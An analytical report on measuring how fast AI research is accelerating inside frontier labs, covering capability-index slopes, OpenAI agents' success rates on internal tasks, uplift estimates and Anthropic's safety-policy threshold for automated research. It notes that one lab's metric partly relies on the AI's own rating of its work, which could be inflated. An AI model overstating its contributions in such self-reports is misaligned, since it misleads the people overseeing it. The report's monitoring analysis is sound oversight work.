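| Public ECI, February 2024 to September 2025, points a year | 12.9 | 15.0 | 14.8 |
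| Public ECI, September 2025 to June 2026, points a year | 22.4 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| Slope ratio from these rates | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Slope ratio from fitted lines | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Horizon doubling time implied by the later rate | 81 days | 108 days | 101 days |
| METR's slope ratio on the AECI | 1.9 | | 1.4 |

The doubling time of 101 days for all developers is close to the 3.6 months (about 110 days) reported from METR's harder tasks in November. Anthropic's 81 days depends on the fragile two-point slope. The fitted line gives 99 days for Anthropic and 100 for the frontier.

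OpenAI has no entry in the last row because its internal index uses different tests. Its loss curve can't be used instead, because the acceleration it shows covers a different period and leaves out reinforcement learning. Testing both companies' internal models on the same benchmarks, and dating each model by the end of its training, would complete the row. Anthropic has said it intends to share data with OpenAI and others, according to oaoage, but sharing existing scores would not be enough unless the tests overlapped.

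## Does AI's success on a company's real work grow as fast as its benchmark scores?

On tasks that would take a person a few hours, AI agents at OpenAI improved during 2026 at roughly the pace of METR's benchmark trend. But they succeed far less often than you would expect from their benchmark results. They may also be progressing more slowly towards reliable success, though companies have published only a few months of data.

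Benchmarks alone can't show whether AI's success on a company's real work grows as fast as its scores. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results, given the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic adds that such scores can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this takes direct evidence from inside companies.

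### How OpenAI scores delegated tasks

OpenAI tracks whether coding agents such as Codex, its own programming tool, succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. As OpenAI explained in September, an AI agent classifies each task as a success or a failure if it can establish the true outcome. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long it estimates a person would need. It leaves out uncertain outcomes and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 different users. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure.

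Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the result a lot. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain. The published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If OpenAI became better at confirming successes, the published rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

Success rates also depend on whether they include tasks where a human helped. In September, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without help. If both reports judge success the same way, an unaided success rate of 13% corresponds to more than 26% with help included, so the two kinds of figure don't belong in one series.

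### The rise from 23% to 46%

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the unaided success rates from OpenAI's November report.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Doubling the success rate doesn't necessarily double the time horizon, so we compare these figures with METR's trend using the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)). The log-odds rose from −1.21 to −0.16 for the shorter tasks and from −1.90 to −0.62 for the longer ones. With the β of 0.86 implied by METR's original results, each doubling of the horizon adds about 0.60. The horizon therefore doubled 1.8 times in seven months on the shorter tasks (once every 4.0 months) and 2.2 times on the longer ones (once every 3.3 months). In METR's latest benchmark trend, from Kinniment and colleagues, it doubles every 3.6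 months.

The success rate is less impressive than its growth. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, its agents still failed at about two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks when working without help.

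### Changes in what researchers delegate

Success varies widely between kinds of work. OpenAI estimates coding agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

With a gap that large, a change in what researchers delegate could produce the whole rise. If they delegated only inference and serving code, agents would succeed 25% of the time. If they then switched 39% of their requests to monitoring, the same agents would succeed 46% of the time overall. OpenAI's researchers did move somewhat in this direction. In January they used agents mainly to write research and infrastructure code, but by August they were using them notably more for technical help and monitoring.

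Delegation can also hide progress, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks. OpenAI says its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. Outside the company, *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share of individual Codex users who had made at least one request that would take a person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Grouping tasks by length removes part of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

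One partial remedy is to apply the new success rates to the old mix of tasks. In this invented example, overall success rises from 23% to 47%.

| Kind of task | March share | March success | October share | October success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 20% | 55% | 40% | 79% |
| Inference code | 80% | 15% | 60% | 25% |

If the mix of delegated tasks had stayed as it was in March, October's success rates would give an overall rate of 36%. Better agents therefore account for 13 points of the rise, and the change in the mix accounts for the other 11. A company could measure the agents' improvement more directly by saving a sample of March's tasks, with the code as it was at the time, and giving them to October's agents.

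Even then, the result would apply only to tasks that researchers choose to delegate. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents produced in August. If researchers keep for themselves the work they expect agents to do badly, 46% overstates how well agents would do on all research tasks of two to four hours.

### Agent workdays measure running time

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. An agent workday is eight hours of running time. A researcher who runs four agents for six hours each adds three agent workdays, regardless of how many problems the agents solve or whether they all work on the same one. A faster model can lower the figure without reducing output, because an agent that finishes a job in half an hour instead of an hour runs for half as long.

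*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) therefore rejects the idea that OpenAI's research had become three times faster. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the same point. It adds that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but this sign of acceleration is also hard to interpret because OpenAI's computing power had grown substantially too.

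By October the average had reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher. Median spending on agents rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. So running time grew about 1.8-fold while spending roughly quadrupled. The comparison is rough because the running time is an average, the spending is a median, and usage is very uneven. In August the top tenth of users already spent over $7,000 a day, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports daily bills of up to $23,000 by November.

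Anthropic's code counts have the same limitation. Its engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but according to The Decoder, the real productivity gain is unclear.

Some of OpenAI's other evidence relates more directly to usefulness. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support. Several teams noticed falling attendance at their help sessions, and one ended its sessions to work on other improvements. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If the staff were also gone for three months, six people with agents would be worth about as much as ten without, an uplift of roughly 1.7. This estimate is based on opinion, since nobody had to make the trade.

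In interviews, researchers were less positive about the agents' judgement. They complained of "AI slop" and said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra had come from people. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What Anthropic and Google record

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research and development is done by AI. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the distinction between work on which AI "collaborates" with people and work that it "leads". Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. For example, Claude might diagnose, repair and test a broken data pipeline, then ask an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

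By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so one eight-hour task counts as much as eight one-hour tasks. The rating depends partly on Claude's own judgement, which could make it too high. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor the figure.

The rise is at least 26-fold in six months, or a doubling about every five and a half weeks. At that pace the share would pass 100% before mid-November, so the pace can't last. The definition also has a threshold that can exaggerate a change. If Claude goes from doing 45% of a typical task to doing 55%, the task moves from one category to the other, although Claude is doing only about a fifth more work.

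The 26% also can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because the 26% is a share of all work and the 46% is a success rate on delegated work. If a company's researchers delegated half their work and agents succeeded at half of that, the share of all work would be 25% and the success rate would be 50%.

Google published data on its internal work in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which it last updated on 13 October, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. Naam used these data and OpenAI's to argue that benchmark forecasts are badly wrong.

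### Naam's comparison

Naam compares time horizons at 80% success, converting ECI scores into METR time horizons for the benchmark side. This gives 26.7 hours for the frontier as of 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

When Naam compares each company's internal data with one of that company's own models, the benchmark horizons are about 6.6 and 6.2 hours, and the gaps shrink to factors of 33 and 41. The choice of benchmark model therefore changes the gap fourfold. The matched comparison is fairer because a company's staff may not have been using the best model available anywhere.

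The size of the gap also depends on the required success rate. METR's 50% horizons are about five times as long as its 80% ones, so 6.6 hours at 80% corresponds to about 33 hours at 50%. OpenAI's October figures imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours on internal work. The gap at 50% success is therefore about 15-fold, less than half the gap at 80%.

Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to score the answers, while real work is messier, even in computer science. Naam credits METR with understanding the problem and working on it.

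### Do the hours mean the same thing?

Naam addresses the objection that the ECI may be the wrong yardstick, and conversions from index scores to horizons can certainly be too high. A conversion from Anthropic's index gave Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon about 1.8 times as long as METR then measured for an early version. Correcting an error of that size would reduce Naam's 33 to about 19. Naam also finds a large gap without using the ECI. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence by the AI Futures Project, are 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. But those horizons are forecasts, so the comparison tests the scenario rather than METR's measurements.

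Differences in how METR and OpenAI count human hours could explain more of the gap. METR mostly timed people who were new to a task, while an OpenAI researcher already knows the company's code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the project, a two-hour task there could therefore be a 10- to 36-hour task on METR's scale. Adjusting for this would leave a gap of about 2 to 7 times.

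Naam's practical warning still holds after this adjustment. A manager who sees a benchmark horizon of 33 hours and gives an agent a task that would take an experienced employee four days will probably be disappointed. But the 33-fold gap doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong by that factor.

### Could Anthropic be much further ahead?

Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Naam calls it irresponsible for Anthropic to redact evidence from METR's assessment while saying it may soon double its pace of progress.

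Anthropic's benchmark scores don't show a lead large enough to close the gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings of the horizon, or roughly 25 points on the public ECI. Anthropic's best model was 2 points behind OpenAI's in September and roughly level with it by late November.

Claude could still do better on real work than its scores suggest, for example because Anthropic has better tools around it or its staff have learned to use it well. To test this, Anthropic would need to publish unaided success rates for tasks grouped by how long they take a person, as OpenAI has done.

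### Tasks that nobody could complete

Agents fail some research tasks for reasons unrelated to their ability. A researcher may ask an agent to get an unworkable idea to work, or forget to give it access to the data it needs. METR bases its task times on successful human attempts, which removes most impossible tasks from its benchmark, but a company's records include them.

Even a few impossible tasks make the measured 80% horizon much shorter. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The table shows how much shorter the measured horizons become, using METR's β of 0.86 for the possible tasks.

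| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times shorter | 2.2 times shorter |
| 15% | 1.5 times shorter | 5 times shorter |
| 20% | 1.8 times shorter | never reached |

This objection is serious for Naam's argument because the headline ratios all use 80% success. How serious it is depends on the share of impossible tasks. A company could estimate that share by asking skilled people to attempt a sample of the tasks that agents failed. People would fail some of them too, as they did in about half of their attempts at METR's longer tasks.

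### Is growth slower as well?

AI can do worse on a company's real work than on benchmarks and still improve just as fast, since a constant proportional gap leaves the doubling time unchanged. Naam claims the gap is also widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* implied.

The two time bands in OpenAI's data partly support this. Using about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the bands, we can fit METR's curve separately for March and October, letting its steepness differ between the two months.

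| Internal horizon | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% time horizon grew somewhat more slowly than METR's, which doubled every 3.6 months. The earlier calculation gave doubling times of 3.3 and 4.0 months because it assumed the steepness, β, stayed the same. The 80% horizon hardly grew. The fitted β fell from 1.00 to 0.66, so success now declines less sharply as tasks get longer. Agents became much better at tasks of several hours, but the fit suggests much smaller gains on short tasks, where they would need to be more reliable for the 80% horizon to grow.

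The 80% result is unreliable because it is extrapolated from tasks of two to eight hours to tasks of about 15 minutes. If the October success rate for the longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes and its doubling time about six months. With 250 independent sessions, a sampling error of three percentage points would be common. Success rates for shorter tasks would give a much better estimate.

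A change in the tasks could also slow the measured growth. If the share of impossible tasks rose from 10% to 15% as researchers became more ambitious, the 80% horizon would fall by a factor of 2.2. That would cancel about four months of growth at METR's rate, which is the entire period Naam's comparison covers. OpenAI also tightened security in its research environment in July and August, which could have made some tasks harder for agents.

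Even the 50% horizon needs a longer record than OpenAI's published comparison, which covers seven months. If each estimate has a standard error of half a doubling (a factor of about 1.4), the first and last measurements would need to be about a year and a half apart to distinguish a doubling time of five months from one of 3.6 months.

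## How much of the growth comes from AI itself, and how much from computing power?

According to Lorica, METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% estimate, so outsiders have to work out how much more productive AI would need to make researchers to cause such an acceleration, then look for evidence of a gain that large.

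### What a slope leaves out

Scores alone can't show why a trend got steeper. For example, Epoch AI points out that when progress sped up in 2024, developers had changed several things at once in how they trained and ran their models.

The answer also depends on whether the question is about growth or acceleration. Suppose a company's index rises 15 points a year, with 5 points from extra training compute and 10 from better algorithms. AI then starts to help with research, and better algorithms add 25 points a year while extra compute still adds 5. Compute now accounts for a sixth of the growth but none of the acceleration, because it was adding the same 5 points before.

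AI can also speed up progress without helping researchers. Todd calculates that revenue at leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026, and notes that more revenue pays for more compute. If a company buys chips with money its models earned, part of its capability growth comes from AI, but an estimate of how much AI helps researchers won't include that part.

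### From researchers' work to a better model

Researchers think of ideas and test them by training small models, which uses experiment compute. The ideas that work become better algorithms. The company then uses these algorithms with much more compute, called training compute, to make a new model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and these calculations use it as a measure of capability.

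A simple formula for the research stage is

a = u^α · x^(1 − α)

Here u is the uplift to researchers' labour, x is how many times more experiment compute they have than they otherwise would, and a is how many times faster algorithms improve as a result. The exponent α is labour's share, between 0 and 1. The formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, which is standard in economics for output that needs more than one input. If α is 0.5, quadrupling either labour or experiment compute alone doubles the rate of algorithmic progress.

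For the second stage, suppose that algorithms used to provide a share s of all progress and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. The overall pace, relative to the old one, is then

p = s · a + (1 − s)

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response by the AI safety group Redwood Research to a claim Anthropic made in April, uses α = 0.55 as the exponent on employee productivity and s = 2/3 as the share of progress that comes from algorithms. If employees are 4 times as productive but have no extra compute for experiments, algorithms improve about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55), and overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast.

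The gain shrinks at each stage, and shrinks further if AI speeds up only part of the researchers' work. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up of engineering makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the relevant labour and algorithms provide perhaps 60 to 80% of progress.

### How much uplift would double the pace?

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, does this calculation backwards. If overall progress has doubled while training compute has grown at its usual rate, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. Setting p to 2 in the second formula gives

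a = 1 + 1/s

Algorithms now have to improve 2.5 times as fast if they used to provide two-thirds of progress, or three times as fast if they provided half, as in the example in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so α is 0.5. With experiment compute unchanged, the uplift to labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives a factor of 4 to 9. Other values of α give very different answers.

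| Labour's share, α | Uplift for algorithms 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 (Redwood Research) | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

Redwood Research considers both 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. So even if we knew algorithms were improving exactly 2.5 times as fast, the uplift could range from about 4 to 21.

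The formula may also overstate the effect of labour, because it lets extra labour make up for any shortage of experiment compute. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 1 for a Cobb-Douglas function and 0 if the inputs only work in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports estimates for research labour and compute that range from fixed proportions to easy substitution. Suppose the elasticity is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses for substitution between research tasks, and the two inputs have equal weight. Making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would then take an uplift of about 30 instead of 6.3, and no uplift could make them improve three times as fast. Redwood Research thinks Cobb-Douglas is closer to the truth, at least for increases of less than 30-fold.

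### Why the uplift has to keep growing

An uplift of 4 to 9 is enough to start the faster pace, but not to maintain it. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each one takes more work than the last. Before AI helped much, companies could keep up a steady pace because their staff and computing power were growing. At a faster pace, researchers use up the easy improvements sooner, but the number of staff grows no faster than before.

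The effect can be large. Suppose that staff and experiment compute each used to grow 2.4-fold a year, close to Tadepalli's figure for staff at AI companies, and that this growth was just enough to offset the rising difficulty. After six months at twice the old rate, researchers have made a year's worth of progress, six months more than their inputs would normally allow. With α at 0.5, labour alone can offset the extra difficulty only by growing another 2.4-fold, so the required uplift rises from 4 to about 9.5. If algorithms improve three times as fast as before, it rises from 9 to about 50 in the same six months.

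Cotra estimates that the uplift is now roughly 10, after several months of faster progress, but says it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower. Redwood Research's figure of 5.3 doesn't account for the rising difficulty.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 in this sense to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, so that they think, read, type and talk ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one person.

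### What METR's 80% means

METR called its 80% figure a guess with substantial uncertainty, according to Bot Mutiny, and gave no separate figures for the stages of training a model. The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, not of all its progress. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, so AI contributed 0.8 out of 2, or 40% of all progress in October. The same calculation gives 18% if the true pace was 1.3 times the old one, which METR said wouldn't surprise it, and 53% if it was 3 times.

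AI's share of the acceleration also depends on the date. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the acceleration started. This fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was getting a delayed gain from reinforcement learning. AI's help could then have grown enough during 2026 to sustain a pace that other factors had started. If so, AI's share of the acceleration over the whole year from October 2025 was below 80%.

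METR's finding on training compute counts against one of the explanations Todd favoured in the spring, that Mythos Preview had an unusually large training run. A large run may still have contributed to the jump in April, but it can't explain why scores kept rising quickly.

With α at 0.5, giving researchers four times as much compute for experiments speeds up algorithmic progress as much as a fourfold uplift to their labour. Extra experiment compute could therefore explain faster progress even if training compute hasn't grown any faster. To separate AI's contribution from that of computing power properly, a company would have to publish its spending on experiments alongside its spending on final training runs.

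### Staff reports of 4-fold and 12-fold uplift

Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally say internal models now give them an uplift of about 12, and notes that this agrees well with the calculated requirement of 10. The agreement isn't strong evidence, because other reasonable assumptions would have given a requirement of 4 or 50.

We can also use the formulas to calculate the pace that the reported uplifts imply. The table uses Redwood Research's two-thirds share for algorithms and ignores the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

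| Uplift to labour | Overall pace if α is 0.3 | If α is 0.55 | If α is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

With α at 0.55, an uplift of 12 should have made progress nearly three times as fast, at the top of the range METR considered plausible. Rising difficulty, a smaller labour share, or staff overestimating how much AI helps them could each reduce that to about twice as fast.

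In its April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity uplift, based on a survey of its staff, and said this was consistent with its own experience of the model. Redwood Research objected that outsiders could not tell what the survey had asked or how long people had spent answering. Its best guess was a 1.55-fold uplift, and it thought well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. A true fourfold uplift would have cut Redwood's median forecast for an "Automated Coder", one of the milestones it tracks, from four years away to 1.3 years.

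Much of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "uplift". Suppose an agent takes an hour to make twenty charts that a researcher would have needed two working days to draw by hand. The charts were made 16 times as fast, but the researcher would never have spent two days on them without AI, so the gain in useful research is much smaller. An answer of "4" could mean that staff would need four times as long to do last week's work without AI. Redwood Research instead asks how much faster people without AI would have to work, at everything they do, to be as productive as they are with it.

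Respondents to a METR survey (2026) said AI tools had made them 3 times as fast, by the median answer, but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. They put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt that the increases in value are this large.

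Anthropic also wrote in April that AI would have to provide roughly ten times as much uplift as it had observed, or about 40-fold, to double the company's overall progress. Redwood Research was very sceptical of that figure, since its own formula requires only about 5-fold, and it understood that the AI Futures Project's model requires about 8-fold. But Anthropic's figure could still be right, because the required uplift is 39-fold if algorithms provide half of all progress and labour's share is 0.3. The dispute over how close Anthropic was to doubling its progress was therefore partly about how much experiments limit research, which a better staff survey wouldn't have settled.

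### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa (2026) estimates uplift from Anthropic's code counts rather than from people's opinions, starting with the eightfold rise in the amount of code that contributors merge per day. If coding is half of a researcher's job, and AI doesn't speed up the other half, a Cobb-Douglas function gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa tried several economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone gave an uplift of more than 2.

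Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion and says that others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, but AI tends to write longer code, and people ask it for tools and tests that they would never have written by hand. If AI uses 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and half of all the new code is useless in practice, the real increase is less than threefold rather than eightfold, and the uplift falls to about 1.6.

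Under Redwood Research's assumptions, an uplift of 2.8 makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast, and an uplift of 1.6 makes it 1.2 times as fast. METR's estimate for October implies that AI alone had made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. The code counts are from the spring and leave out help with planning, analysis or writing, so they are compatible with METR's estimate but don't establish it.

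### The trial in which developers felt faster

People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 expert developers working on major open-source projects. Forecasts had ranged from a 24% to a 40% improvement in speed, but the developers took 19% longer with AI tools than without. Afterwards they still believed the tools had made them 20% faster (Complex Systems, *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*). METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown.

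The slowdown finding is out of date, since the trial tested tools from February to June 2025. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026) consider its data unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI.

Such refusals probably make the measured benefit too small. Suppose AI makes half the developers 10% faster and the other half three times as fast. If everyone in the second half refuses to give it up, the trial will measure a speed-up of only 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably measure working time for people who ran several agents at once. The raw results showed some evidence of a speed-up. Becker and colleagues think AI was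 probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but they call their data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

The developers who took 19% longer but believed they were 20% faster overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their reported 12-fold uplift would be about 8-fold, which is still close to what Cotra's calculation requires. But the error may well be larger when people estimate the value of a year's research instead of the time they spent on a single task. METR cited its earlier research on this gap between belief and measurement when it criticised Anthropic's staff survey in May.

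### If computing power sets the pace

Some researchers explain the growth of the time horizon without giving AI's labour any role. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the observation that the horizon and the computing power used for research and training both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, so that

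growth of horizon = γ · (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. They also assume that experiment compute is the only input to better algorithms. If ideas get harder to find at a constant rate, algorithmic progress settles at a fixed multiple, k, of the growth in experiment compute. When both kinds of compute grow at the same rate,

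growth of horizon = γ · (1 + k) · growth of compute

The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to compute's growth rate. If compute grows half as fast, METR's doubling time of 131 days becomes 262 days.

To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same algorithms but differ in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon rose with compute roughly in a straight line, with a similar slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after adjusting for models that had used their compute inefficiently. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, because they tested only two families and the line levelled off slightly at the top.

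They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, which imply slower growth from about 2028. Models would reach a 50% chance of completing a one-month task in 2029 on the old trend, but in 2033 with the slowdown. At 80% reliability, the slowdown would delay one-month tasks by seven years. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown begins.

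These dates are already doubtful. Recent models can reportedly finish tasks that take a person a work week, and they need only about two more doublings to reach a work month. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that would happen around the middle of 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown. The slowdown could still delay when models can finish longer tasks.

In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* also forecast that compute would limit growth. It estimated that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of companies' compute spending. The horizon was still growing about tenfold a year in November 2026, so the prediction will have failed unless growth slows during 2027.

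### The share that comes from algorithms

Tadepalli credits Whitfill and colleagues with the estimate that 46% of the horizon's growth comes from better algorithms and the rest from more compute, and uses a range of 31 to 71%. At 46%, algorithms alone would double the horizon about every 285 days on the trend since 2023, compared with 131 days for algorithms and compute together.

The smaller the share of progress that comes from algorithms, the larger the uplift Cotra's calculation requires. At a 46% share, algorithms have to improve 3.2 times as fast to double overall progress. With α at 0.5, this takes an uplift of 10, and more if ideas get harder to find. The required uplift is about 6 at a 71% share and about 18 at 31%.

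People found most of the algorithms behind the 46%, so that figure isn't AI's share of the growth. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, better algorithms come from more experiments, so both parts of the growth would eventually stop if companies stopped adding compute.

Tadepalli makes nearly the opposite assumption. In that model, research consists of tasks that either people or AI systems perform, and compute matters because it runs the AI systems. The model leaves out limits on experiments and training runs. Progress can keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips if AI takes over new research tasks quickly enough and also gets cheaper to run quickly enough. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Nearly half of the uncertainty came from one input, the rate at which AI gets cheaper to run.

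Anthropic's recent record is some evidence against the view that progress depends on compute alone. On that view, the pace of progress could not have doubled unless compute had also started growing faster, and METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the change. Faster growth in experiment compute could still explain it. Whitfill and colleagues also say their model stops being accurate once research labour, whether human or AI, becomes the main limit on better algorithms.

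## What happens when a growth rate is used as a safety threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy depends on how much faster the company's progress has become and how much of the increase comes from AI, neither of which outsiders can determine precisely. If the pace has doubled and AI is plausibly a large part of the reason, the company has crossed one of its safety thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic called the risk from automated research very low. In November it told investors that it might be about to cross the threshold.

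### What counts as dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated research. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which two conditions must hold:

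- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI's aggregate capabilities.
- It must be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable" to automated research, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

The condition about causes is easy to meet, because AI's role only has to be plausible. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration meets it. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher considered hiring the biggest factor, but disagreement among well-informed staff doesn't make AI's role implausible.

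The condition about speed is harder to apply. Anthropic doesn't specify how confident it must be, or which index to use. Using Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, METR found a ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic's models and 1.4 for all developers' models, and the policy's phrase "AI aggregate capabilities" could refer to either group. The condition also uses the word "expect", so a forecast about the next model can count immediately, without waiting a year to observe two years' worth of progress.

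### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic requires a doubling relative to both "the rate we'd expect" and the "fastest rate of extended progress" that it has observed without significant help from AI. A footnote in the policy defines "extended" as at least three model generations, so one lucky release can't set the baseline. Because the second baseline is the fastest such rate, Anthropic also can't make its recent progress look faster by comparing it with a slow period.

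This wording can change the ratio substantially, as results on the public Epoch Capabilities Index show. Anthropic's ratio of 1.7 on that index uses its average rate from February 2024 to September 2025 as the baseline. Most of the growth in that period came in the first year, between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the rate was 15.5 points a year. Using that rate as the baseline gives a ratio of 1.4. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead gives a baseline of 17.3 points a year and a ratio of 1.3, but this period contains three generations only if the October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet counts as a generation.

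METR's baseline is the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, so its ratio of 1.9 isn't exactly the ratio in the policy. The difference may be small on the AECI, where scores rose about 14.7 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to METR's early rate of 15.3.

The comparison with "the rate we'd expect" can be more demanding. Let p be the current pace relative to the old one, and f AI's share of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been

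1 + (1 − f) · (p − 1)

If p is 2 and f is 0.8, this comes to 1.2, so the actual pace is 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. With the same f, p must reach about 2.7 for AI to have doubled the pace in this sense. On this strict reading, METR's central judgement of "about twice as fast" is below the threshold, although METR also considered a threefold pace plausible. Cotra compares the current pace only with the past one, and concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

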